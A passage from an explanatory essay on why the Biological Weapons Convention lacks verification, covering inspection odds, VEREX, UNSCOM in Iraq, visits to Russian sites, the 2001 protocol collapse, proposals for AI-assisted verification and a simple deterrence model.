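| A third visit to sites flagged twice | 2.0 | 0.2 | 89% |
| One visit to all sites, with declarations that cut the false alarm rate to 1% | 3.2 | 20.0 | 14% |
| One visit to 40 sites chosen from intelligence, 3 of them illicit | 2.4 | 1.9 | 56% |

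Repeated visits remove nearly all the false alarms, but by the third round about half the violators have escaped detection. The figures in the table are also optimistic because they are based on each visit being independent of the last. Heavy guarding will make a vaccine plant look suspicious on every visit, and inspectors will keep finding nothing at a weapons plant that has been cleaned well. A second visit is therefore worth much more if the inspectors do something different, such as checking the purchase records.

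Declarations help because they give inspectors something to compare with what they see. A high-security laboratory is less suspicious if its government has already declared it, and a false declaration is itself evidence. Good intelligence does the most to improve the odds of detecting a violation, but it has to identify the right sites.

### Twenty-one measures

At their review conference in September 1991, the convention's parties asked for a technical study of verification. The group they set up, usually called VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. Its mandate was to look for measures that could show whether a country was developing, producing or keeping biological weapons, and to judge those measures only on scientific and technical grounds.

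The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) assesses 21 verification measures. The group's first list had twelve off-site measures, including declarations, satellite surveillance and reading the scientific literature, and nine that required access to the site, such as interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples and installing monitoring instruments. The experts asked whether each measure could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would expose trade secrets.

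The group agreed that no single measure could establish whether a country was complying. Combinations looked better, and the group tried out five, one of which joined declarations and shared information with satellite surveillance and visual inspection. Some combinations were more useful than the same measures used separately, because inspectors could use the results of one measure to decide where to use another. But combining measures left some weaknesses in place and could make a few worse. The group concluded that some of the measures would help strengthen the convention.

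The experts also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets, but the experts thought the question needed more work.

VEREX worked by consensus, so it could adopt only conclusions that sceptical governments accepted. It did not design an inspection system or estimate how many violators one would catch. It found that many of the measures would need agreed lists of agents, which the convention avoids and which would be hard to draw up.

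### Four years in Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991. Iraq had little choice about admitting its inspectors, who could go anywhere without notice, copy any record and take any sample.

Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq used the four months before the first biological inspection to remove documents, decontaminate buildings and prepare cover stories. It then admitted to military research at one site, Salman Pak, but described its main production plant, Al Hakam, as a civilian facility.

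Inspectors first saw Al Hakam in September 1991 and thought it odd because it had air defences and bunker-like buildings, and its supposed products made little economic sense. But their samples, which only one laboratory analysed, were negative. The plant's safety standards were also so low that Western experts doubted anyone would make dangerous germs there, but Iraq had accepted more risk than they would have. A spring 1994 report, described by CBW Events, still ruled the site out and concluded that UNSCOM knew all there was to know.

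The inspectors also visited a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah for years and judged it legitimate, although it had made botulinum toxin in 1990 after only minor changes. Foreign governments sent them tips about suspicious sites, but none of those sites turned out to be involved, and the tips did not mention Al Hakam or Al Dawrah. In October 1991, UN chemical inspectors supervised the destruction of empty bombs without recognising that they had been built for germs.

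Inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme by accounting for its growth media, the nutrients on which laboratories grow microbes. Iraq had imported 42 tonnes, but inspectors could find only 22, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarises a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack. Iraq said that hospitals had used the rest, but the types and amounts were wrong for that. UNSCOM confronted Iraq with the evidence in early 1995, and that July Iraq admitted producing agents in bulk at Al Hakam. Material accounting therefore worked in biology, though inspectors tracked a purchased ingredient rather than the germs. This would have been harder in the Soviet Union, which had a large industry of its own.

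In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads, and that it had used Al Dawrah and another civilian site. Iraq had already made its admission about Al Hakam before Kamel defected, although people sometimes credit him with exposing the whole programme.

The inspectors also seem to have kept the programme from restarting. UNMOVIC found no evidence of biological weapons work after 1991, and its *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that Kamel and other senior Iraqis described inspections as a deterrent. Sanctions may have contributed too.

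Inspectors could not establish that Iraq had no biological weapons left, because it had destroyed its weapons and the records in secret and its earlier lies had made it hard to believe. Some inspectors suspected that it had made two to four times as much agent as it declared, according to NTI's *Iraq Biological Overview*. UNMOVIC later found some evidence of extra production but thought Iraq had destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991. American-led searchers reached similar conclusions after the 2003 invasion.

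### Two days at a time in Russia

Britain and the United States had no such powers over Moscow. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, describes them in his chapter *The Trilateral Agreement*, in the same 2002 yearbook as Rissanen's.

The first visits were to four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations beforehand had given the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare explanations. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories by claiming that quarantine rules applied. At Vector, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said the explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects.

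The joint statement of September 1992 made the visits more formal. In October 1993 and January 1994, Western teams went to four Russian sites, including Obolensk again. At three of them they found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. But Russia defined a site by its legal boundaries, which kept the teams from fully exploring neighbouring facilities. Later rules limited visits to two days. Russia never opened its military institutes, where the most important evidence probably was.

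Russia also insisted on return visits. A Soviet team that toured Pine Bluff in December 1991 saw derelict bunkers and filling lines, and claimed that the United States had a mothballed capability. In early 1994 Russian inspectors went to two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly says that these visits alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry and helped lead the United States to reject a verification protocol later. The process faded out in 1996, when the United States did not answer a letter from the Russian foreign minister.

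The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, but they could not show whether Russia had stopped its biological weapons program. Kelly thought defectors' information had been crucial, because the teams had little else to check their hosts' explanations against. The inspectors in Iraq had weaker intelligence but could keep coming back, and they needed the repeat visits because they were wrong about so much at first.

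### Why chemical weapons are easier

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a verification system, which the biological treaty lacks. Its parties declare their stocks and relevant industrial plants, and an international organisation in The Hague inspects them. A party can also demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspects.

Chemical weapons are easier to count than biological weapons because an army needs much more of them. A chemical stockpile cannot regrow after inspectors have watched its destruction, and some of the ingredients have no use except in weapons. The chemical industry was also more willing to accept verification. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector quoted by Revill and colleagues, attributes this partly to its "historical guilt" about helping to make the weapons. Biotechnology companies had no similar history and worried about their trade secrets.

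A ban on chemical weapons is also hard to verify, though less so. Many chemicals and chemical plants are dual use too, and inspectors mostly check what governments have declared. In 2017 inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons stockpile. The following year someone used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed the Russian state.

### How much detection is enough?

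Supporters of verification can reasonably argue that it only has to make a large programme risky. Suppose inspectors in the earlier example visit just 100 of the 2,000 sites each year, chosen at random. Each illicit site has a 5 per cent chance of being visited and a 4 per cent chance of being caught in a given year. If all four illicit sites belong to one government, the chance of catching at least one is about 15 per cent in a year and 80 per cent over ten years. Both figures exceed the 10 per cent that Alva Myrdal had suggested might be enough to deter a violation. However, the inspectors would also raise about five false alarms a year.

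Some evidence suggests that governments respond to the risk of inspection. The Soviet Politburo ordered its germ stocks destroyed while it was worried about chemical weapons inspectors, but the research continued, so the fear of inspection had only a partial effect.

The tools have improved since VEREX. Revill and colleagues point to online trade data, sharper satellite images and microbial forensics, which can help trace a germ's origin. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, still sees a gap between what is technically possible and what governments think. Artificial intelligence could help to sort public records, but Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, call its use for detecting weapons programmes largely untested. An AI system that relied on public data would also examine the most open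 countries most closely. In 2025, 113 countries submitted yearly declarations, but 74 of them kept theirs restricted, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*.

There are also many more biology laboratories to watch than in 1993, and some factories can now switch quickly from one product to another.

Sceptics can point out that conditions in Iraq were unusually favourable for inspectors. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the inspectors still needed four years to prove that it had produced agents in bulk. UNMOVIC doubted that future inspectors would get the powers they had in Iraq. A treaty that governments joined voluntarily would probably give inspectors access closer to what they had in Russia. Inspectors might never notice a small programme in a single laboratory, and a clean report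 could make other countries less careful. Honest countries would suffer most of the harm, through false accusations and exposure of their commercial and defence secrets.

These objections are convincing against any claim that verification can provide certainty. They are weaker against a system meant to find large programmes, since the Soviet programme had dozens of sites and Iraq's left 20 tonnes of purchases unaccounted for. Whether such a system is worthwhile depends partly on what governments would do with a suspicious finding. By Kelly's account, Britain and the United States already had an impressive collection of intelligence on the Soviet programme by the mid-1980s, but it took Pasechnik's defection to get senior policymakers' attention.

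## Why has no inspection system been added since?

The early 1990s were the best time since 1972 to add inspections to the convention. Russia had admitted to the Soviet programme, UN inspectors were investigating Iraq's, and in 1993 governments signed a chemical weapons treaty that provided for factory inspections. The parties to the biological convention spent six and a half years negotiating something similar. In July 2001 the United States rejected the result, and the parties have not returned to formal negotiations on inspections.

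### Four aims in one mandate

At the 1991 review conference, the United States blocked negotiations because it thought no international system could verify the ban, according to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004). It agreed only to the VEREX study. President Clinton's officials shared these doubts but thought a protocol (a supplementary treaty) could still deter cheating by making biological work more open. In September 1994, a special conference of the parties created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate the protocol.

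Each bloc put its own aim into the group's mandate. Western countries wanted better yearly declarations and measures to promote compliance. Developing countries and China wanted measures to carry out Article X, the convention's promise of peaceful exchange in biology. Russia wanted definitions of the convention's terms.

The definitions Russia proposed included threshold quantities, below which a site holding a germ or toxin would count as complying. Article I sets no such amounts, and under it a stock's legality depends on its purpose. A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention because it did not know what the words meant. Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, suspects that Russia was trying to protect an illegal programme. He has an interest in blaming other countries, but the proposal would have made such a programme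 easier to defend.

### What the draft would have required

By 2001 the working draft was 343 pages long and full of brackets around disputed wording. On 30 March the chairman, Tibor Tóth, who had also led VEREX, offered a shorter text with his own compromises. Brugger's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* describes its main measures.

| Measure | What it involved | Main limits |
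|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | Yearly reports on the most secure laboratories, work with listed agents, and some other biodefence and production sites | Smaller defence sites exempt; other high-containment laboratories covered only if they met conditions on size and activity |
| **Random visits** | Short visits to declared sites, to increase confidence in the declarations | A cap for each country and site; many large drug plants exempt at least until the protocol's first review conference, due within five years of its taking effect |
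| **Clarification visits** | Visits to settle doubts about a declaration, or about a site that a country should have declared | Consultation had to come first, but the visit could then be compulsory |
| **Field investigations** | Investigation of an alleged attack on the territory of the country asking for it | Went ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council voted to stop it |
| **Facility investigations** | Investigation of a suspect site | Needed a majority of the Executive Council |

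The Executive Council would have run a new organisation for the treaty, similar to the one for chemical weapons in The Hague. No country would have had a veto over investigations. Had this system existed at the time of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the United States could have asked for an investigation of the military institute, and the Soviet Union could not have stopped the vote.

The Soviet Union could still have kept the inspectors out. Rosenberg argues in *Allergic Reaction* that an open refusal would have drawn attention that might have slowed its build-up. This seems optimistic, since the programme continued through years of American accusations over Sverdlovsk. But a refusal would have given other governments a clear breach to cite, which the 1972 treaty did not.

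### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001, Donald Mahley, head of the American delegation, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. The US State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the reasons at length.

The main objection was that there were too many places to hide a programme. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they changed too often for anyone to keep a complete list. Countries would declare an almost random selection of their sites, and inspectors would visit a random few of those. Suppose a country has 5,000 relevant sites and declares 100, and inspectors visit five a year. A site picked at random would then have a one in a thousand chance of a visit in any year. Most visits would also go to countries with large biological industries,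 which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat.

Mahley argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention was the wrong model, because the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable factories. He still held this view in 2010, when he called that treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the negotiations (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

Mahley's other objections concerned the harm the protocol would do to the United States. It had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and so had the most to lose from exposure. He said that visitors might work out trade secrets from the layout or capacity of a factory, and that a company that hid too much might look guilty. He also said that some governments were using the talks to attack export controls, and that the text lacked provisions the Senate would require before approving a treaty.

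The government did not publish the full review behind the decision. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that an official said the review had found 37 problems. Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

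### What the defenders said

The result of the review had leaked, so Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a molecular biologist, was able to answer most of these objections shortly before Mahley spoke. She thought American officials were judging the protocol by a standard it was never meant to meet. The United States considered a treaty verifiable only if a violation could be detected with high confidence before it became a military threat. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that his government had never expected the protocol to meet this standard, but wanted more openness, which could make cheating harder.

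She also answered the problem of numbers with an argument from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. A government that wants to make germ weapons would prefer to hide the work in a commercial plant, where there is an innocent reason to buy the equipment. If it must declare the plant and inspectors might visit, it will probably move the work to a secret site. The government would have no cover story for that site, and intelligence agencies that found it could ask why it was not declared. Visits could therefore make cheating harder even if inspectors never entered a weapons plant.

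This is the best argument for the protocol, but it assumes that a visit to a commercial plant would worry a country that was cheating. Years of fruitless visits to Al Dawrah in Iraq suggest that it might not. The argument also applies only to plants that a country would have to declare, and the draft left out many others.

By Rosenberg's account, the United States was responsible for much of that weakness. It had insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites, opposed declarations of production plants other than vaccine plants, and secured a ban on sampling during visits. It had also weakened the purpose of random visits from confirming declarations to increasing confidence in them. Its officials then complained that the text did not cover all the relevant sites. Ward does not dispute that American policy was confused, and describes a struggle inside the government from 1995 to 2000 between officials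 who wanted a system like the one for chemical weapons and those who wanted something much smaller.

The defenders had some evidence that visits need not expose trade secrets. Other countries had reported twelve trial visits during the negotiations, and in every case they concluded that visits would increase confidence and that hosts could protect confidential information. The United States had reported none. But trials at cooperative sites cannot show how much inspectors would learn from a host with something to hide.

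The editorial in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), from the Harvard Sussex Program run by Meselson and Julian Robinson, asked how the United States would now settle its suspicions about three Russian military sites, including the one at Sverdlovsk. It also argued that routine US declarations of legitimate biodefence work would reassure other countries, but that learning of the work from a leak would alarm them. The same month, the press revealed secret American projects that included a model germ bomb. Those projects may have given the government a reason to dislike declarations, though Mahley's statement mentioned biodefence only in general terms.

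Former American officials also criticized the decision. James Leonard, the US ambassador in Geneva in 1969, told a House hearing that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws, according to the introduction to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001).

### Would the others have agreed?

An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol at the final session. In *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, Pearson, Dando and Sims count more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries as having backed Tóth's text as the basis for a decision. Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001) reports that the previous session, in the spring, had ended with applause.

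Ward describes the same spring session as an approaching "train wreck". China called the text discriminatory. Russia found parts of it unacceptable and, with China, wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. When the Americans had earlier cited Sverdlovsk as the reason for such investigations, the Russian delegation had again blamed tainted meat, despite Yeltsin's admission. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds. Iran said there would be no protocol unless the dispute over export controls was resolved. On 4 May a group including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the old draft with its brackets.

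Both accounts may be accurate, because a delegation could accept the text as the basis for a decision without accepting all of it. Some of the objections were probably bargaining positions. Ward acknowledges that China and several developing countries had also challenged the chairman's text late in the chemical weapons talks, then settled for concessions. But he thinks the opposition was much broader this time. Mahley quoted a delegation that was still demanding, in the week of the rejection, that export control groups dissolve once the protocol took effect.

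An agreement was therefore possible but far from certain. There was also little room for a different bargain. In the US State Department's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley told reporters that investigations of suspect sites might have some value, and that the United States had not listed them among its main difficulties. But Russia, China and Pakistan wanted to restrict investigations more than any other measure. A smaller protocol built around investigations might have suited Washington better, but it would have met more resistance from those three countries.

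Because the United States withdrew so early, the other objectors never had to say whether they would block the text themselves. Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. The delegations could not even agree on a report of their work, because some wanted it to blame the Americans and others did not.

### The drug industry

Many people blamed American drug companies, but Mahley denied that their lobbying had decided the matter and said that every agency had weighed the protocol's security benefits against its drawbacks. Industry did influence the draft, which let the host country control visitors' access and did not require confidential information in declarations. By making the visits less informative, these concessions strengthened the argument that the visits were useless.

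The companies' trade association, PhRMA, did not oppose every kind of visit. It wrote a joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists (posted online by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2016). Under the rules it describes, a visiting team would negotiate its access with the host. The host could protect confidential information, but would have to make every reasonable effort to answer the team's questions in another way. Rosenberg thought that American officials had encouraged the industry's complaints and used them as cover for concerns of their own. She pointed out that drug plants already admitted inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration and from countries that imported their products.

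Meselson blames PhRMA more directly. He told Statecraft that the trade group had assumed visits would be bad for business without, as far as he knew, asking any chief executive. Over lunch, he asked Roy Vagelos, a biochemist who had run Merck, about visits. Vagelos answered, "We would welcome verification!" He explained that a chemical company selling a bulk product guards its methods because it can lose its customers to a rival that makes the product a few cents cheaper. The price of a drug, by contrast, mostly reflects research, clinical trials and marketing, and the company could sue if a visitor copied a manufacturing step. Vagelos would have kept inspectors out of the research laboratories, where work might not yet be patented.

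This is one executive's opinion, as Meselson remembered it two decades later. Meselson calls Vagelos Merck's chief executive, but Vagelos had retired from that post in 1994, and the lunch took place after the United States had left the talks. Meselson also remembers PhRMA as a new organisation, but it was an old association with a new name. The exception for research laboratories is also important because a small weapons programme could fit inside one. Still, the story suggests that the industry was less united than its lobbyists implied. More than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers later helped CSIS, a Washington research institute, plan trial inspections of company sites.

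### Consensus and Article X

After the collapse, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate at the November 2001 review conference. The dispute forced the conference to suspend its work for a year. When it resumed, the parties settled for yearly meetings on topics such as national laws and disease surveillance. The group has not met since August 2001, although the parties have never formally abolished it.

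The parties make decisions at their meetings by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The treaty does not require consensus for amendments. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but only for those that do. Supporters of inspections could in theory have gone ahead without the United States, but the system would not have covered the country with the largest biotechnology industry, and probably not the countries they most suspected either.

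Consensus also allows a government to block one part of a package until it gets what it wants in another. Developing countries have long argued that they bear the convention's duties without receiving the benefits of Article X. They object mainly to the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western countries that coordinate controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. The complaint is understandable, since a government can lose access to equipment for a vaccine plant because another government distrusts it, and has no right to appeal.

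In the 1990s several of these countries proposed an appeals panel of independent experts, whose majority decision would bind the exporter. Ward explains that Western governments would not accept this because, to justify refusing a sale, an exporter would have to show that the buyer was working on weapons, which would often require revealing secret intelligence. Developing countries also proposed in 1999 that technical assistance visits should take priority over random visits when there were too many requests, which could have left no random visits in a busy year.

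Tóth's text left national export controls alone and required countries only to report on them. This made it much closer to the Western position than Mahley's complaints suggested, and that was one reason Iran and others disliked it.

### A treaty with four staff

The 1972 convention did not create an organisation and provided for only one review conference. Nicholas Sims, writing in the same Harvard Sussex bulletin, recalls that in 1980 it was "touch and go" whether there would be a second. In 1991 the parties nearly created a small secretariat. They set up an Implementation Support Unit with three staff in 2006, and in 2022 agreed to add a fourth. The organisation that enforces the chemical treaty has about 500 staff. The biological treaty's yearly budget was about $1.4 million around 2020.

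The treaty's four staff in Geneva can arrange meetings and collect declarations, but they cannot check what 189 countries report. Many countries report little anyway. Smith and colleagues found that 60 parties had submitted a declaration every year since 2020, 76 had done so in some years, and 35 had never submitted one. They attribute the gaps more to a shortage of staff and expertise in national governments than to political resistance. The Geneva staff is small partly because governments are deadlocked over what the treaty should do, and so are unlikely to agree to pay for more people.

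### Trump's AI proposal

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025). By early December, Fluegel had found no further action by the Trump administration. He urged diplomats to treat the speech as a chance to win American support for more modest improvements.

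Smith and colleagues studied how AI might help check compliance with the convention, and concluded in March 2026 that the idea had not gone beyond exploratory discussion. In theory, AI could search satellite images, scientific papers and yearly declarations for patterns worth a closer look. But the public data are incomplete and easy to misread. The convention also has no body that could test the software, hear an accused country's reply or decide what to do next. Without agreed rules for choosing data and checking models, governments would probably argue about the software as well as the evidence.

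The researchers thought AI would be more useful for the routine work of filling in declarations. A language model could extract information from scanned forms and national laws, draft tables for an official to check, and flag a laboratory that was in the previous year's report but missing from the new one. No government was known to be using AI this way for the convention. It could help countries that do not report because they lack staff, though many of them also lack the computing systems and expertise to run it. It would not help against a government that deliberately leaves out a weapons laboratory.

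AI models have improved a great deal since that study, but better models would not remove its main objections. A more capable model could find more suspicious patterns in public records, but it would not provide access to a closed military institute, and a government accused on the basis of an American model's output would have an obvious reason to reject the result.

### The working group

The 2022 review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, Article X, scientific advances and the treaty's organisation and finances. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the group's ninth session, in August 2026. Delegates made progress on a mechanism to review new science, including how often it would report. They remained deeply divided over transfer controls.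 Some stressed access to technology for peaceful purposes, while others stressed their right to refuse a sale. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, kept reminding them that they had only five negotiating days left.

Those five days began on 7 December 2026, when the group opened its final session in Geneva. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on their report that week, warning that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons more accessible. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, the delegates were discussing a scientific review mechanism, measures on cooperation and assistance, and a path towards stronger compliance and verification. Such a path would lead at most to further talks, not directly to inspections. Any recommendations will go to the next review conference, in 2027, where a single country can again block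 them.

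## Has the ban worked without verification?

By formal measures, the convention has done well. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, 189 states had joined by May 2025, four had signed without ratifying, and only four had done neither. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs could still defend a biological arsenal as ordinary policy. Now no government says that it has or wants biological weapons, or that using them in war would be legitimate.

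But membership is a poor guide to compliance. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records, was breaking the treaty from the day it took effect.

### The cases that came to light

Three offensive programmes after 1972 are well documented. The Soviet programme was by far the largest. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War, so it was not a full party when it built its arsenal. South Africa ratified in 1975 but ran Project Coast, a small military programme, from 1981 until the early 1990s. Part of the project's work was to find poisons to use against individual opponents of apartheid.

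Outsiders learned of the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes through political upheaval or military defeat, not through the convention's own procedures. A defector and then the collapse of the state exposed the Soviet programme. Iraq's defeat let inspectors in, and much of the South African story came out before the Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998.

This makes it very hard to count violations. Three known cases suggest about four in all if three-quarters of secret programmes eventually come to light, but nine if only a third do. Nobody knows the real fraction, and a closed dictatorship that has never collapsed or lost a war would be the least likely to appear in the count.

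Claims of success have the same problem. In a 2025 article for *Science*, Richard Stone credits the convention with closing more than 20 offensive programmes since 1975. The article does not list them, and the figure seems too high, because several of the best-documented programmes ended for other reasons. Britain gave up offensive work in the 1950s, Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and Iraq stopped under inspections and sanctions.

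The rarity of use is also only limited evidence that the treaty has worked. No government is confirmed to have used biological weapons in war since Japan did in the 1940s, although suspicion still surrounds an anthrax outbreak during Rhodesia's civil war. But there was no confirmed use between 1945 and 1972 either, when owning the weapons was legal. The treaty may have helped to preserve a restraint that already existed.

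Toxins may be a more recent exception. Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, notes that European governments say Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, was poisoned with a toxin found in poison dart frogs. These governments have treated the case as a breach of the chemical treaty, though the biological one also covers toxins. One reason may be that the chemical treaty has an organisation that can investigate.

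### Who accuses whom

The U.S. State Department (2025) publishes the best-known list of suspected violators. In its April 2025 findings, which cover 2024, the department accuses two countries of breaking the convention and raises concerns about two others.

| | American finding | Evidence offered in public |
|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | Has an offensive programme | Renovation of a former Soviet military virus institute; yearly declarations that never mention defence ministry sites |
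| **North Korea** | Has an offensive programme | Ability to produce agents; one declaration, in 1990, with nothing to report |
| **Iran** | Raises concerns | Toxin research and flexible production capacity; two incomplete declarations since 2011 |
| **China** | Raises concerns | Military research on marine toxins; no account of a programme that the United States thinks ran until at least the late 1980s |

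None of the evidence in the right-hand column would prove a violation. The department admits that it has trouble distinguishing some of Iran's permitted work from work the treaty would forbid. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official quoted in Stone's article, calls the public report "the visible tip of an underwater mountain of intelligence". Outsiders have to take this on trust, and American intelligence has been badly wrong before. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recall that the 2002 US intelligence conclusion about Iraq's weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. The analysts were not troubled by the lack of direct evidence because Iraq was good at hiding things.

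The American list of suspected countries has also changed. According to Arms Control Today, an earlier report, covering 2002 and 2003, named six countries as having or seeking biological weapons. Two of them, Cuba and Syria, do not appear in the 2025 findings. They may have stopped, or the original evidence may have been weak.

Russia rejects the charges and makes its own. It says it is renovating the virus institute for defence. In 2021 its foreign ministry dismissed that year's American report as "information noise", Arms Control Today reported in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. In 2022 Russia became the first country to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI, alleging that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the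 other ten members abstained.

In May 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced an investigation into American funding of 120 laboratories abroad, more than 40 of them in Ukraine. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry then cited documents from Gabbard's office as further evidence that Ukraine had broken the convention. The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases. A map cannot show the purpose of that work, and neither can satellite pictures of a renovated institute.

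Private talks have not settled much either. Stone writes that American defence officials raised the marine toxin research with their Chinese counterparts in 2019. China broke off the talks, and in 2020 Chinese officials alleged that the US Army had released the COVID-19 virus as a weapon, which the United States denied.

In October 2026 the United States warned Russia that it was failing to meet its international health obligations by withholding details of the death of a worker from a Siberian plague research centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). Russian officials had given conflicting accounts (Atlantic Council, *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory*, 2026). The death is not evidence of weapons work, but foreign governments depended on what Moscow chose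 to tell them, much as they had after the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1979.

### Restraint, false comfort or indifference

Meselson thinks the ban restrains governments even without inspectors, because it supports a norm against biological weapons. He told Rezek that any state that used them, or even admitted to having them, would risk drastic international action, so owning them could make it less secure. Every known programme since 1972 has been secret, which fits this view. Secrecy also makes the weapons less useful, because a secret arsenal cannot deter anyone and most of a country's officers cannot train or plan with it. The Soviet Union accepted these drawbacks and expanded its programme anyway, so at least in that case, the norm affected the government's public statements much more than its actions.

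Critics answer that an unverifiable treaty binds honest countries and gives them false comfort about the others. Giordano (2025), of the US National Defense University, holds a moderate version of this view in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*. Giordano agrees that the norm "still matters immensely", but fears that praising the treaty without updating it will lead governments to quietly accept that they cannot detect violations.

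The Soviet programme is strong evidence for the critics, but it is easy to overstate the harm the treaty did. The United States gave up little by joining because it had already renounced the weapons. The treaty also gave only limited false reassurance, since American agencies suspected a violation by early 1980, although some outsiders, including Meselson, were too trusting for most of that decade. Without the treaty, the Soviet programme would have been legal and probably just as secret, and Britain and the United States would have had no breach to protest about in 1990.

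A third view is that the weapons were so unattractive that the treaty changed little. Iklé came close to it in his 1974 testimony, and Fort Detrick's trouble finding military buyers supports it. This view explains why Britain and the United States gave up the weapons before any treaty required it, and perhaps why nobody used them between 1945 and 1972. It does not explain why the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to develop them, or why Iraq put germs into missile warheads.

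The three views disagree less when applied to particular countries. Indifference explains the US case well, and the critics are right about the Soviet Union. Meselson's argument probably matters most for governments in between, which might find some use for the weapons but have a lot to lose. These cases are the hardest to observe, because a government that considers a programme and decides against it rarely leaves a public record.

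### When a government keeps a ban that nobody checks

A simple condition shows how the same treaty could suit one country and fail to hold another. Let *V* be the value to a government of a secret arsenal, after paying for it. Let *p* be the chance that others expose it, *C* the cost to the government if they do, and *M* any moral or domestic cost it bears even if the secret holds. The government keeps the ban when:

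*V* < (*p* × *C*) + *M*

The figures below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | *V* | *p* | *C* | *M* | (*p* × *C*) + *M* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 2 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 30 | Complies |
| **Soviet Union** | 30 | 0.1 | 40 | 1 | 5 | Cheats |
| **Soviet Union with inspectors** | 30 | 0.4 | 40 | 1 | 17 | Cheats |
| **Soviet Union with inspectors and a heavier penalty** | 30 | 0.4 | 100 | 1 | 41 | Complies |

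The United States had judged the weapons nearly worthless, and it had a Congress and a press that might uncover a secret programme. In this example, it would comply even with no chance of exposure, because *M* alone is greater than *V*. Inspectors would give it no further reason to comply, though they might reassure others.

Soviet leaders evidently valued the weapons much more and had no free press to worry about. In the example, inspectors who quadruple the chance of exposure still don't deter them unless the penalty for exposure also rises. Alva Myrdal suggested that a 10 per cent chance of detection might be enough, which therefore depends on the penalty. With these Soviet figures, the penalty *C* would have to exceed 290, more than nine times the value of the arsenal.

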